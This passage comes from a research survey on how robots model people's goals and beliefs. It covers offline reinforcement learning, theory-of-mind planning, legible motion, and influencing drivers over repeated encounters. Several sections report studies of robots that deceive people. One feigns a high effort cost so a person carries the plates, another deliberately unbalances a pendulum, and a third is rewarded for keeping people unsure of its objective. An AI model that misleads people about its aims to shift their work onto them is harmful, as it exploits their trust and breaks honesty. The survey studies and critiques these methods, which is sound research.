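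The first average is taken over recorded states and grows mainly with the highest action value in each state. The second lowers the penalty when actions that people took have high values. Suppose a state has one recorded action worth 2 and one unseen action that the network values at 6. With α = 1, the penalty is log(e² + e⁶) − 2 = 4.02. If the unseen action's value falls to 0, the penalty drops to 0.13, so training lowers that value. The robot can still learn the plate trick because people did put plates on counters, even if never for this purpose.

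With stitching, the agent will overestimate what placing a plate achieves if the people who picked up a nearby plate were about to serve anyway. Recorded traffic data has the same weakness.

In the first experiment, the recordings were 20 games of 1,200 steps under the normal rules, plus 5 in which one player secretly received a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters. The researchers then changed the rewards. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with the agents, for a total of 30 games of 400 steps per method in each kitchen.

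Offline reinforcement learning earned the highest average reward on both the original and the changed tasks, ahead of imitating all the recordings, imitating the ten best, and Fictitious Co-Play, which had the advantage of a simulator. In one game, the agent left a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients, and the partner dropped an onion to plate the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in the recordings had used this tactic. However, they report no significance tests, and the results of the 30 games are not independent because only ten people played them.

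### Inferring the partner's strategy during a game

Some influence should stop once it has worked. If the agent stands between its partner and the onions until the partner switches to tomatoes, further blocking wastes time. In a second version of the method, Hong and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the partner's latent strategy. A network summarises the partner's behaviour over the last four states in eight numbers, and is trained so that these numbers can be used to predict the partner's next action. Training also discourages large changes in the estimate from one step to the next. The agent's value estimates and choices then depend on this strategy estimate as well as on the state of the kitchen. Unlike LILI, this method lets the strategy change during a game.

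For each of two new kitchens, the researchers recorded 20 games of 1,200 steps. One player knew that tomato soups counted double, and the other knew only that some information was missing. The same ten people then played 30 games of 400 steps with the new agents. The method with the strategy estimate earned the most. An agent that received the same recent history but did not have to predict the partner's actions earned noticeably less. An offline version of LILI did much worse than the new method, as did imitation and offline learning without any history.

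To check whether the reward came from influence, the researchers paired every agent with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the methods then did about equally well, so the new agent was not just better at cooking. This is stronger evidence than their other check, which found that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. Every game starts with empty pots, so some of that increase would happen even without influence.

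### Assuming that people have goals

Behaviour cloning learns what people do without modelling why. A structured model, as in inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that the person is pursuing an objective and learns only that objective's weights. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in simulated driving. An autonomous car in the middle lane, with a human driver behind it, is approaching two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. Its best move is to merge left in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room.

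Both models first learned from a simulated human driving alone. The structured model already included the driver's desire to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room, and the robot car merged in front without any data on how drivers respond. The black-box model's training data contained no reactions to other cars, so it predicted none, and the robot car waited.

More data helped the black box only if it was the right kind. Recordings of the driver near a car going at constant speed did not help, because they showed only mild reactions. Letting the car collect its own data didn't help either. The car never tried to merge in front, so its data had no examples of a driver making room, and without them its model didn't predict that merging would work. The black box matched the structured model when trained on data from a car that was already merging in the best way, but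 it needed about ten times as much data. A third approach, which learned the car's policy directly without predicting the human, used several orders of magnitude more data and still performed far worse.

The structured model had an unfair advantage at first, because the simulated driver followed its assumptions exactly. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways, for example by adding blind spots, shortening how far ahead the driver planned, or making the driver aggressively try to stay in front of the car. The structured model still did at least as well as the black box, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, which led a short-sighted planner to attempt a merge that happened to turn out well later. The researchers expect black-box models to perform better in general when they have enough of the right data.

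The choice therefore depends on what the robot will do that its data don't cover. A black box has little basis for predicting responses to new behaviour, while a structured model gives confident predictions even when its assumptions are wrong. Some tests don't distinguish between the two. In an earlier version of the task, the car came up behind the driver to make them move over, and almost any prediction of the driver's response produced the correct plan.

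### Realistic models and useful ones

Researchers usually judge a human model by how closely its behaviour resembles recordings of people. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) asked whether the most realistic models also make the best partners for training robots. They built eight models of drivers from German motorway recordings and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained robot policies with each model, using three random seeds, then tested each policy against all the models for its task, which had been refitted to separate recordings.

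They scored each measure of realism by its "regret", which is 0 if the model that the measure ranked as most realistic was also the best training partner, and 1 if that model was the worst.

| Measure of realism | Driving | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference across hand-chosen features, such as speed | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in acceleration alone | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance between compressed trajectories | 0.85 | 1.00 |

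The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of two sets of trajectories. When the researchers used a neural network to compress the trajectories, its regret in driving ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on the network's size. No measure was reliable across both tasks and all settings.

These measures are also doubtful indicators of realism. A simple neural network with a crash rate of 63 percent ranked as the most realistic driver by the average difference in features. Cars that steered and accelerated at random ranked second, with a crash rate of 91 percent. Two of the rule-based models never crashed but ranked well below the random cars.

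Even so, training with crash-prone partners could be useful. Policies trained and tested with a standard rule-based model called IDM earned an average reward of 26.9. Policies trained with five other models did better when tested with IDM, and three of those five models had crash rates of 45 to 63 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult partners make a policy more robust, provided their behaviour still has some structure. Policies trained with the random cars did poorly.

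The overall ranking of training partners depends on an average over all eight test models, five of which crash far more often than people do. This average favours policies that have learned to cope with very bad drivers. The IDM comparison avoids this problem, but it also used only simulated humans. The study gives good reason to distrust realism scores for choosing a training partner, but it doesn't show which partner would best prepare a robot for real people.

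### Learning one worker's habits

A factory robot may do the same job with the same person many times a day, so it can start from a general model and fit it to that person. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026), in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a system called RAPIDDS that does this between rounds. For each task, it estimates how long the worker takes and where the worker's body will be. It then searches for the schedule and robot movements with the lowest cost:

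cost = completion time + γ · closeness to the worker + λ · repetition in who does what

Here γ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping its distance. The last term makes the robot vary the division of work in early rounds, so that it sees the worker do different tasks. In the simulations, λ fell to zero halfway through.

In the main test, a robot arm mixed paint from a left and a right tray while a person prepared a vice and then clamped a workpiece in it. A person who clamped with the left hand blocked the left tray. The robot had to choose its mixing order before it could see which hand the person would use, so reacting quickly was not enough.

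The robot starts with an estimate from earlier workers and corrects it after each round. Suppose half of them used the left hand, so the predicted closeness at the left tray is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the robot gives this estimate the same weight as one observation, the estimate rises to 0.75 after one left-handed round and 0.88 after three. The robot then learns to use the left tray first, while the person is still preparing the vice. With a very high γ, the robot initially stands still while the person clamps the piece, but stops waiting once it can predict which hand the person will use.

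Thirty-two people did seven rounds with each of four versions of the system. The robot stayed significantly farther from people when it learned where they moved (p < .001), and learning how long they took significantly reduced the time cost (p < .005). People preferred the versions that learned their movements (p < .005) and said the robot got in their way less.

The experimenters had told participants which hand to use and trained them to paint quickly or slowly, so their habits were unusually consistent. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that real workers get tired and react to what the robot does. RAPIDDS assumes that a worker's habits stay the same, so if the robot's schedule changed them, the system would at first plan around the old habits.

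## Modelling what a person believes about the robot

Suppose the merging car plans to drop in behind the driver in the next lane. The driver sees it close to the lane line, assumes it is trying to go first, and slows down to let it in. The car slows down too, so neither goes first. This can happen even if the car has a good estimate of what the driver wants, because it has no estimate of what the driver thinks the car is trying to do.

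Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others, and researchers divide it into orders. With a zeroth-order model, the car predicts from speeds and positions alone that the driver will keep slowing. With a first-order model, it attributes a goal to the driver, such as avoiding a collision. With a second-order model, it also represents the driver's mistaken belief that the car wants to go first, so it can work out that dropping back sharply would correct it. A third-order model would also include what the driver thinks the car believes about the driver's goal.

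### The interactive POMDP

An ordinary POMDP treats other agents' actions as noise in the way the world changes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, introduced the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, which adds a model of the other agent to the hidden state:

interactive state = (physical state, model of the other agent)

The robot's model of another agent can be as simple as a fixed probability for each action. It can also describe a rational agent with its own reward and beliefs, including beliefs about the robot. The robot can't observe these beliefs directly, and it can change them only by doing something the other agent, such as a driver, can see.

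To update its belief, the robot uses each candidate model to predict what the other agent did. It then works out how the world would have changed, what the other agent would have observed, and how that agent would have revised its beliefs. The robot gives more weight to the candidates that best fit what it observed itself.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game in which one door hides a prize and the other hides a tiger. An agent gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which it hears from the tiger's side 85 percent of the time. Two growls from the left raise the probability that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 0.97. On the agent's last move, opening the right-hand door has a higher expected score than listening once this probability is above 0.9.

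When a second agent plays the same game, the game places the tiger behind a random door again each time either agent opens a door. If the second agent opened one between the two growls, the first growl gives no information about where the tiger is now, and the probability is only 0.85. The first agent needs to know whether this happened. It can listen for creaks, and it can also estimate what the other agent has heard and whether that was enough to make it open a door. An agent that treats the other's actions as noise can only discount all its old evidence a little.

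Beliefs about beliefs could nest forever, making the calculation impossible to finish, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a fixed level. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent can model others as level-0 agents, and so on. If the robot considers M models at each level, solving the problem at level l requires solving on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even one POMDP can be intractable.

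In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) reduced the computation needed to track nested beliefs by keeping a random sample of them at each level. Their method doesn't reduce the number of possible plans the robot has to consider.

### Level-k reasoning and how deep people go

Level-k reasoning needs much less computation because it uses only one model per level. A level-0 agent follows a fixed rule without thinking about others. A level-1 agent chooses its best response to a level-0 agent, a level-2 agent responds to a level-1 agent, and so on. Finding what a level-3 agent does takes three best-response calculations.

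In an example from *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (2016), a level-0 driver brakes hard for an obstacle and ignores the car behind. A level-1 driver changes lanes instead, because they assume that the driver behind is level-0 and might brake too late. *CHARMS* (2025), another driving model, also has each driver assume that everyone else is one level lower, on the grounds that people tend to overestimate their own reasoning.

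The choice of level-0 rule can decide the outcome. In the earlier merge game, if a level-0 driver always holds speed, a level-1 car waits. A level-2 driver expects the car to wait and so holds speed, and the pattern continues at every level. If a level-0 car always merges, a level-1 driver yields and a level-2 car merges.

The planner in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019) starts by assigning equal probability to a driver being level-1 or level-2, and updates those probabilities as it observes the driver's actions. It learns nothing about the driver's level when drivers of both levels would hold speed.

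Much of the evidence on how deeply people reason about others comes from a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick 50, level-1 players pick 33, level-2 players 22 and level-3 players 15. Most people play at level 1 or 2 and few go beyond 3, according to *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025). The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) cites an average level of 1.5 from a large collection of games. In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017), the answers of 34 out of 50 adults suggested first- or second-order reasoning.

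People can reason at deeper levels with practice and feedback. Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, studied 553 people playing variants of rock-paper-scissors. Some of them faced programmed opponents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. About 78 percent of these players worked out the right level for each opponent, and 79 percent could reason at level 3. Nobody needed more than level 3 to beat these opponents, so the study doesn't show people's limit.

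Drivers have less time to think and rarely meet the same opponent repeatedly. *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021) found that a sufficiently rich level-0 model captured most of the behaviour in two large sets of traffic recordings. Deep reasoning may not help machines much either. The 2017 survey describes artificial agents that gained little from reasoning beyond depth 2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors and negotiation.

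### Motion that reveals the robot's goal

Motion is legible if an observer can tell early what the robot is trying to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa studied this for robot arms in 2013. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes how that line of work produced arm movements that swing away from the objects the robot is not reaching for, even though this makes the path longer. In a later experiment by Dragan and colleagues, people found working with a legible robot more fluent and felt it was more collaborative.

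Persiani and Hellström argue that legibility requires a second-order theory of mind, because the robot has to predict what the observer will conclude about its goal. Their robot takes the observer's inference to be a version of the Bayesian goal inference from the maze study and applies it to its own plans. For each possible goal, it calculates

R = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the actions seen so far

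If the goals are equally likely at first, the observer's belief in each goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ makes the observer more confident.

Suppose a robot could be heading for either of two shelves, each 10 steps away, and its first few steps lie on a shortest path to both. R is 1 for each shelf, so the observer gives each a probability of 0.5. If the robot instead starts on a wider path, so that the whole trip would take 11 steps to the correct shelf and 14 to the other, R is 0.91 for the correct shelf and 0.71 for the other. With τ = 0.1, the observer's belief in the correct shelf rises to 0.88, and the robot takes one extra step to get there.

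The observer may also have a different picture of the task from the robot's. In one of the paper's examples, a robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander watches its position on a map that doesn't show obstacles. If the robot detours around rubble, the commander could think it is going to another room. The robot therefore judges each route's legibility using the commander's map and the route's cost using its own map. It picks a route that keeps clear of the other rooms, even though this means crossing some obstacles.

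Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals per problem. The robot generated up to 200 plans for its goal, scored each one after every step, and chose the plan with the best average. With no penalty for length, the legibility score was 1.54 times that of the shortest plan on average, but the plans were 2.09 times as long. In one block-stacking domain, they were about six times as long, because repeating some actions kept raising the score. With a moderate length penalty, the score was 1.16 times as high and the plans were 1.36 times as long. The tests used the formula in place of a human observer, so they don't show how much sooner a person would recognise the goal.

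### Teaching a person how the robot moves

A person steering an unfamiliar robot arm may misjudge how it responds, for example because one of its motors lags. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, had the robot model how the person's understanding changes with experience. If m is the person's current picture of the robot's physics, then

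next m = f(initial m, everything the person has seen and done so far)

The robot learns f from recordings of people getting used to the arm. Nobody can observe m, so the robot is trained to find an f that makes the recorded actions sensible, given what each person would have believed at the time. In general, the robot would have to solve a new planning problem every time m changed. Tian and colleagues avoid this repeated planning by treating the physics as linear and the person's reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for the person's best action.

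The robot then plans with m as part of the state. Its reward is higher when m is close to the truth and lower when the robot departs from the person's commands. The arm carries out the average of the person's command and the robot's.

The robot found a plan that exaggerated the arm's fault at first. Suppose the arm drifts by 15 millimetres and a person initially expects no drift. On each attempt, they move their estimate a fifth of the way toward the drift they see, so after three attempts they expect about 7 millimetres. If the robot makes the arm drift by 30 millimetres instead, they expect about 15 after three attempts, which matches the real drift, and the robot can stop exaggerating.

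Twelve people provided the training data. In the test, ten others used hand gestures to guide the arm around four points on a table. Their commands were significantly closer to the best ones when the robot taught them than when they learned alone (p = 0.001), but they did not feel that they performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). Each person made only three attempts of about a minute per condition. The measurements come from the teaching period, so they don't show whether the improvement lasted.

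The same method can change what people want. In simulations where only one of three trays had room, the robot pushed hard early to get the person to switch to that tray. Tian and colleagues assumed that the robot knew which goal was best.

### When a teacher misjudges the learner

A person teaching a robot can also be wrong about what the robot has understood. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) studies this with a card game. The teacher knows a rule, such as "red cards go in bin 1, blue cards go in bin 2, and green cards can go in either". The teacher sorts one card at a time, and a virtual learner replies with a statement about what it believes.

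When teaching a rule, people tend to show typical examples, here red and blue cards, and neglect cards that would rule out other rules. If all the red cards so far have been diamonds, the learner can't tell whether colour or shape matters, although the teacher may think it's obvious which one does. Confirmation bias can make this worse by leading the teacher to expect the learner's replies to be about the rule the teacher has in mind.

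The second-order learner keeps several models of the teacher, which differ in how strong these biases are. It gives more weight to the models that correctly predict the teacher's cards, and uses them to estimate what the teacher thinks the learner knows. When this estimate differs enough from what the learner actually knows, the learner adds a correction. For instance, it might reply that the teacher seems to be teaching it that the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. Callaghan and colleagues use the I-POMDP only to track beliefs, which avoids the computation needed to solve it.

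They analysed data from 30 people, who each taught three learners. The two comparison learners could not produce such corrections, so they sometimes gave two statements about their own uncertainty instead. One did this when the second-order model would have produced a correction, and the other did it at random moments.

After double statements, people chose significantly more informative cards with the second-order learner than with either comparison learner. After single statements, both learners that used the second-order model's timing did better than the one with random timing, so both the timing and the content of the feedback seem to have helped. People also rated the second-order learner's feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

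They were no more confident that the learner understood, and teaching it was neither faster nor more pleasant. They used somewhat fewer cards, but the overall difference among the three learners was not quite significant. Many said they couldn't tell the learners apart. The task was simple enough that people often found a good way to teach whichever learner they had.

Teachers also make the opposite mistake of underestimating the robot. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025) pointed out in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* that these teachers may keep explaining things the robot already knows. The later study counted the cards people placed after the learner had worked out the rule, and the second-order learner did not reduce that number.

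### Taking advantage of trust

A robot that can predict what a person will conclude about it can also mislead them. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) give the example of a robot and a person setting a table. Each wants more plates on the table but would prefer the other to carry them. On each of two trips, either the robot or the person can carry up to two plates. Each agent's payoff is the number of plates on the table at the end, minus an effort penalty for each trip. The penalty is the square of the number of plates the agent carries on that trip, multiplied by 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person.

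If the person knew the robot's cost, the robot would carry two plates on both trips. It would earn 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4, and the person would earn 4. But the person doesn't know the cost and assumes the robot acts as if they did. The robot therefore carries one plate and stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates on the second trip. With three plates on the table, the robot earns 2.8 and the person earns 2. If the person initially thought all costs from 0 to 1.5 were equally likely, they now estimate the cost at 0.67, more than three times its true value.

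Suspicion helps only if the person has some idea of the truth. A fully rational person, who realises that the robot might be trying to influence them, still estimates the cost at 0.57 from the same starting belief and still carries the plates. If they already thought the cost was probably low, one plate would not convince them otherwise, and the robot would do better to carry everything.

In another simulation, the robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal. The robot began by pulling the table away, which nobody had programmed it to do. This convinced the simulated person that the robot placed a high value on saving effort, so the person pushed harder. Both did better than under the two other strategies tested, partly because the person had at first greatly underestimated how much the robot valued saving effort. If the person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the pull was wasted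 effort and the robot could do worse than with the other strategies.

Ten volunteers then balanced a simulated pendulum with a virtual robot whose objective was to keep the pendulum upright while getting people to do more of the work. At the start of some trials, the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum. People did more of the work in those trials (p < .001), and the pendulum stayed upright for less time (p < .05). They agreed much less that the robot was trying to keep it upright, giving an average rating of 3.45 out of 7 compared with 5.60, but were about as confident that they understood its objective.

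The researchers wrote the unbalancing strategy by hand, so the study shows that such behaviour can mislead people, but not that a planner would find it in practice. They intended it for a benign use, to stop rehabilitation robots from helping patients too much. A robot might also gain from keeping a person uncertain about its objective, especially when they meet repeatedly.

### Theory of mind learned from data

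Researchers can train a network to predict other agents instead of specifying how people form beliefs. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on many artificial agents moving around small grid worlds, and it learned to predict a new agent's actions from a few examples of its behaviour. It could also predict that an agent would act on a false belief, for example by heading for an object's old location after the object had moved unseen.

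Many researchers now test large language models that have no special training for the task. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) designed games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different move. In one game, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20. A player earns a large bonus for choosing a number exactly 3 below one neighbour's, and a smaller bonus for choosing one exactly 7 above the other's. Starting from 20, players at successive levels choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on. A model that only subtracted 3 each time would go wrong at the fourth level.

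Four language models played accurately up to depth 10 when given a description of how deeply their opponent reasoned. Their errors came from using the wrong number of reasoning steps rather than from miscalculating a best response. When they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves, their accuracy dropped sharply, though how much varied by game. They did much better when they explicitly reasoned about the opponent's thinking.

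A robot would usually face the harder version, because a self-driving car, for example, isn't told how deeply another driver is thinking. It would also have to infer the driver's "moves" from a few seconds of motion, which these games don't test. Good play also doesn't show how a model reaches its answers. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) notes that recent tests focus on whether language models reason strategically and don't isolate how they do it. Zhang and Sarkar also cite work in which performance fell sharply when researchers replaced well-known games with randomly generated ones, which suggests that some of the apparent skill was recall.

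### An objection to modelling minds

In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that hidden mental states are the wrong foundation for social robots. Jung objects to three assumptions: that behaviour gets its meaning from the mental state behind it, that understanding people requires inference, and that a passive observer has all the information needed. The argument draws on conversation research, which treats meaning as something people produce together. For example, whether a raised hand counts as a greeting depends partly on how the other person responds.

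On this view, a robot should learn policies for starting an interaction, keeping it going and repairing it when it breaks down. Each action is a kind of hypothesis that the other person's response can confirm or correct. For instance, when the merging car moves toward the lane line, the move might become a request, a threat or a mistake depending on what both drivers do next. The car should be ready to respond to any of these instead of settling on an interpretation in advance. Jung accepts that theory of mind has led to major advances but expects it to plateau in the range of social situations robots can handle.

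Jung cites the 2016 driving planner by Sadigh and colleagues as evidence that robots don't need to infer mental states, but that planner relies on an estimate of what drivers want. The same group's information-gathering car probes drivers with its actions, as Jung recommends, to infer whether they are paying attention. A robot can therefore combine taking part in an interaction with inferring hidden states.

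A robot also needs some way to represent facts that affect what a person will do but aren't visible in the interaction. Two teachers may place the same card, one because they think the learner already understands colour and the other because they think it doesn't, and each needs a different reply. A policy trained only to keep the interaction going would have to learn this distinction from earlier cards, and would then in effect be tracking the teacher's belief.

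The critique is more convincing about fixed interpretations. The legibility benchmarks assume that an observer reads motion according to a formula. A real observer might ask a question, step aside or misunderstand, and the robot would have to respond. Jung doesn't test the alternative against a system that models beliefs, so it is still unknown how much the alternative would improve a robot. Researchers also disagree about what theory of mind in a machine should be. In their introduction to *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) ask whether it should resemble the human kind at all.

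### Which tasks need which order

A robot needs to model a belief only if people who hold different beliefs would call for different actions from it.

| Task | What the robot has to represent | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting routine traffic | How drivers usually move | Zeroth |
| Helping a cook | What the cook is making | First |
| Teaching someone to steer an arm | How the person thinks the arm moves | First |
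| Moving legibly | What the observer thinks the robot wants | Second |
| Correcting a teacher | What the teacher thinks the robot knows | Second |
| Exploiting a trusting person | What the person thinks the robot wants | Second |
| Dealing with a suspicious person | What the person thinks the robot is trying to make them believe | Third |

Teaching someone to steer an arm is first-order because the arm's drift is a physical fact, like the position of a wall, even though the arm is part of the robot. The plate-carrying example is the only case here that needs a third order. A robot that treats a suspicious person as trusting may bring one plate and wait for help that the person never gives.

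## Keeping influence over repeated encounters

The Stackelberg planner got drivers to slow down or change lanes in the 2016 simulator study, but it assumes that a driver will respond to the same move in the same way every time. Someone who meets the same car every morning can learn that it backs off when they refuse to yield, which leaves them little reason to yield.

### How the influence wears off

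Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a simulated autonomous car that planned as a Stackelberg leader. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver and lost reward for collisions. It modelled people as wanting to get far along the road without crashing or leaving it, which is what their on-screen score rewarded. Each participant met the car 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Forty-five people took part online, watching the start of each encounter and then choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals, after practising without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores.

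Online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < .001). The change was significant on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout (p = .248). Few people yielded at the roundabout even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

The in-person drivers got significantly further along the road by the end, so the car was slowing them less (t(29) = −5.952, p < .001). The change was clearest at the roundabout (t(9) = −5.6, p < .001) and weaker on the highway and at the intersection (t = −2.4 and −3.1, both p < .05). The roundabout results may differ between the two formats because a two-option menu can't capture a driver who still yields but gives up less ground.

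The study had no comparison car that drove normally. Practising on an empty road doesn't teach people how to get around another vehicle, so some of the improvement might have happened with any car. But drivers do respond to how a car drives. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found in a simulator study that people responded significantly differently to automated cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that adjusted to the driver.

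### Adding a slow variable

Sagheb and colleagues' remedy is a human model with two hidden parts. The fast variable z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The slow variable φ is the rule by which that strategy changes, such as "slow down if the car cuts in, otherwise speed up". In each situation s,

a_H = π_H(s, z)

next z = g_short(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

next φ = g_long(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

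If the car cuts in often enough, φ may change to "speed up as soon as the car drifts this way", and the same move then has the opposite effect.

The robot plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a POMDP where the robot sees part of the state directly. It sees the positions of both cars and has to infer z and φ from the driver's actions. Like LILI, it maximises its total reward over all encounters, but it also considers how its actions will change the driver's rule.

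One of the paper's simulated drivers starts as a follower but becomes a leader if the car has cut in during more than three of the last six encounters. A crash turns the driver back into a follower. A car that cuts in every time therefore faces a driver who has stopped yielding by the fifth encounter. If the car cut in only every second time, it would never trigger the change. With the payoffs of the earlier merge game, where merging in front of a yielding driver is worth 3 and waiting is worth 0, it would average 1.5 per encounter. Its behaviour would also be completely regular, so a robot doesn't always need to be unpredictable to keep its influence.

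Sagheb and colleagues show that older methods are simplified versions of this framework. Dropping φ and assuming that the person can see the robot's upcoming actions gives a Stackelberg planner. The person's strategy is then a response to a plan the robot already knows, so nothing is hidden from the robot. Latent-strategy methods such as LILI and RILI keep z but treat φ as constant. They also assume that everything hidden will become known at the next step, so the robot works from a single best guess and has no reason to probe. When a person's rule changes, such a robot has to learn the new rule from scratch, and it can't foresee that its own behaviour will cause the change.

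In simulations, the full method slowed drivers more than the Stackelberg planner did, with fewer collisions. It also influenced simulated people more often than a latent-strategy method did in a pursuit game, an overtaking task and a task where the robot and person reached for the same object. The driving comparison favoured the full method because its model already contained the two roles the simulated driver switched between. A real driver might change in ways the model doesn't include.

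The full problem is also hard to solve, because every person nearby adds another z and φ, and the set of possible beliefs quickly becomes too large to search. All the experiments involve one robot and one person.

### Rewarding uncertainty

When the full problem is too large, designers can simplify it without dropping φ entirely. In the one-step method, z stands for what the person wants and φ for what the person believes the robot wants. The robot assumes that it will learn everything hidden two steps from now, so it has to consider only one change in beliefs. This leads to a modified reward:

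total reward = task reward + λ · H(φ at the next step)

H is entropy, so the robot earns extra reward for leaving the person unsure what it is trying to do. This differs from legible motion, which makes the robot's objective easy to infer, and from Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying example, in which the robot gained by giving a person a false belief about its objective.

Suppose a person believes with probability 0.8 that a drone is the defensive kind, which tends to give way, and not the aggressive kind, which tends to push ahead. Each kind is four times as likely as the other to behave in its typical way. If the drone gives way again, the probability rises to 0.94 and the entropy of the person's belief is 0.32 bits. If it pushes ahead, the probability falls to 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit. The entropy term therefore gives pushing ahead an extra 0.68λ. If pushing ahead lowers the task reward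 by 0.5, the drone does it when λ is above about 0.74. After a few aggressive crossings, the person would expect aggression, and the entropy term would then favour giving way.

The merge game shows why uncertainty can make people yield. Suppose a driver has to decide before they can tell whether the car will go through with its merge, which it does with probability p. On average, yielding is worth p to the driver and holding is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p, so yielding is better when p is above 2/13, or about 0.15. A car that insists in only 16 percent of encounters could therefore get a rational driver to yield in all of them, provided the driver believes the car might really not stop. A car that always went ahead would be just as effective and perfectly predictable. Uncertainty is useful to a car that must sometimes give way to avoid a crash, because drivers can't tell when it will.

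In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) first proposed this entropy reward and acknowledged that such robots may "mislead" people. They compared it with adding random noise to the car's controls and with rewarding the car for reaching unfamiliar states. The car with the entropy reward slowed all five kinds of simulated driver significantly more than the Stackelberg car or the noisy car did.

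Two of those simulated drivers imitated real participants from the first study. One was trained on the participants' first four encounters and the other on their last four. This partly answers the worry that the researchers designed the simulated drivers to suit their method. But imitation models usually react only to the current situation. If these did too, they had no beliefs about the car, so the car must have slowed them by moving differently rather than by confusing them.

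### Tests with a drone and a driving simulator

To test the one-step method, Sagheb and colleagues had 11 people carry blocks back and forth across a room while a drone flew across their path. The drone earned reward for speed and backed away if the person insisted on going first. Each person had 25 encounters with a Stackelberg drone, which always gave way at the same distance, and 25 with the one-step drone, which switched at random between giving way early and giving way late.

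The Stackelberg drone spent significantly more time backing away (t(327) = 13.02, p < .001). The test uses 328 pairs of measurements, although 11 people with 25 encounters each would give 275, and it treats the pairs as independent. Time spent backing away also depends partly on the drone's own rule, since a drone that gives way only at close range will reverse less often even if people walk as before.

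People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the Stackelberg drone, but the increase in the time it spent reversing from the first eight encounters to the last eight was not significant (p = .09). The drone study therefore gives only weak evidence that influence decayed.

The driving study used the full framework. Twenty people drove alongside three cars, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used a Stackelberg planner, another used the same planner with random noise added to its controls, and the third approximately solved the full problem. The third car slowed people significantly more than the other two in both settings (p < .001). At the intersection it also had fewer collisions than either of them, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy car (p = .87).

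These tests compare averages over all the encounters. They don't measure the change from first to last, so the claim that the third car's influence lasted is based on a less formal comparison of early and late encounters. They also appear to treat 600 encounters from 20 people as independent.

Participants rated the third car harder to predict than the Stackelberg car (p < .05) or the noisy one (p < .001), and felt they had to change their own driving more. The third car's reward contained no entropy term, so its unpredictability came from the planning itself, perhaps helped by the solver's random sampling. The noisy car lost its influence. Its small random changes in steering and speed left the overall manoeuvre easy to foresee, and people learned to avoid it.

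### Trading influence against trust

Drivers dislike cars they can't predict. In a merging study, *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant complained of "abrupt speed changes, non-predictable driving behaviour" from an automated car. The loss of trust may also last, since people's trust recovers slowly after an automated system fails, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

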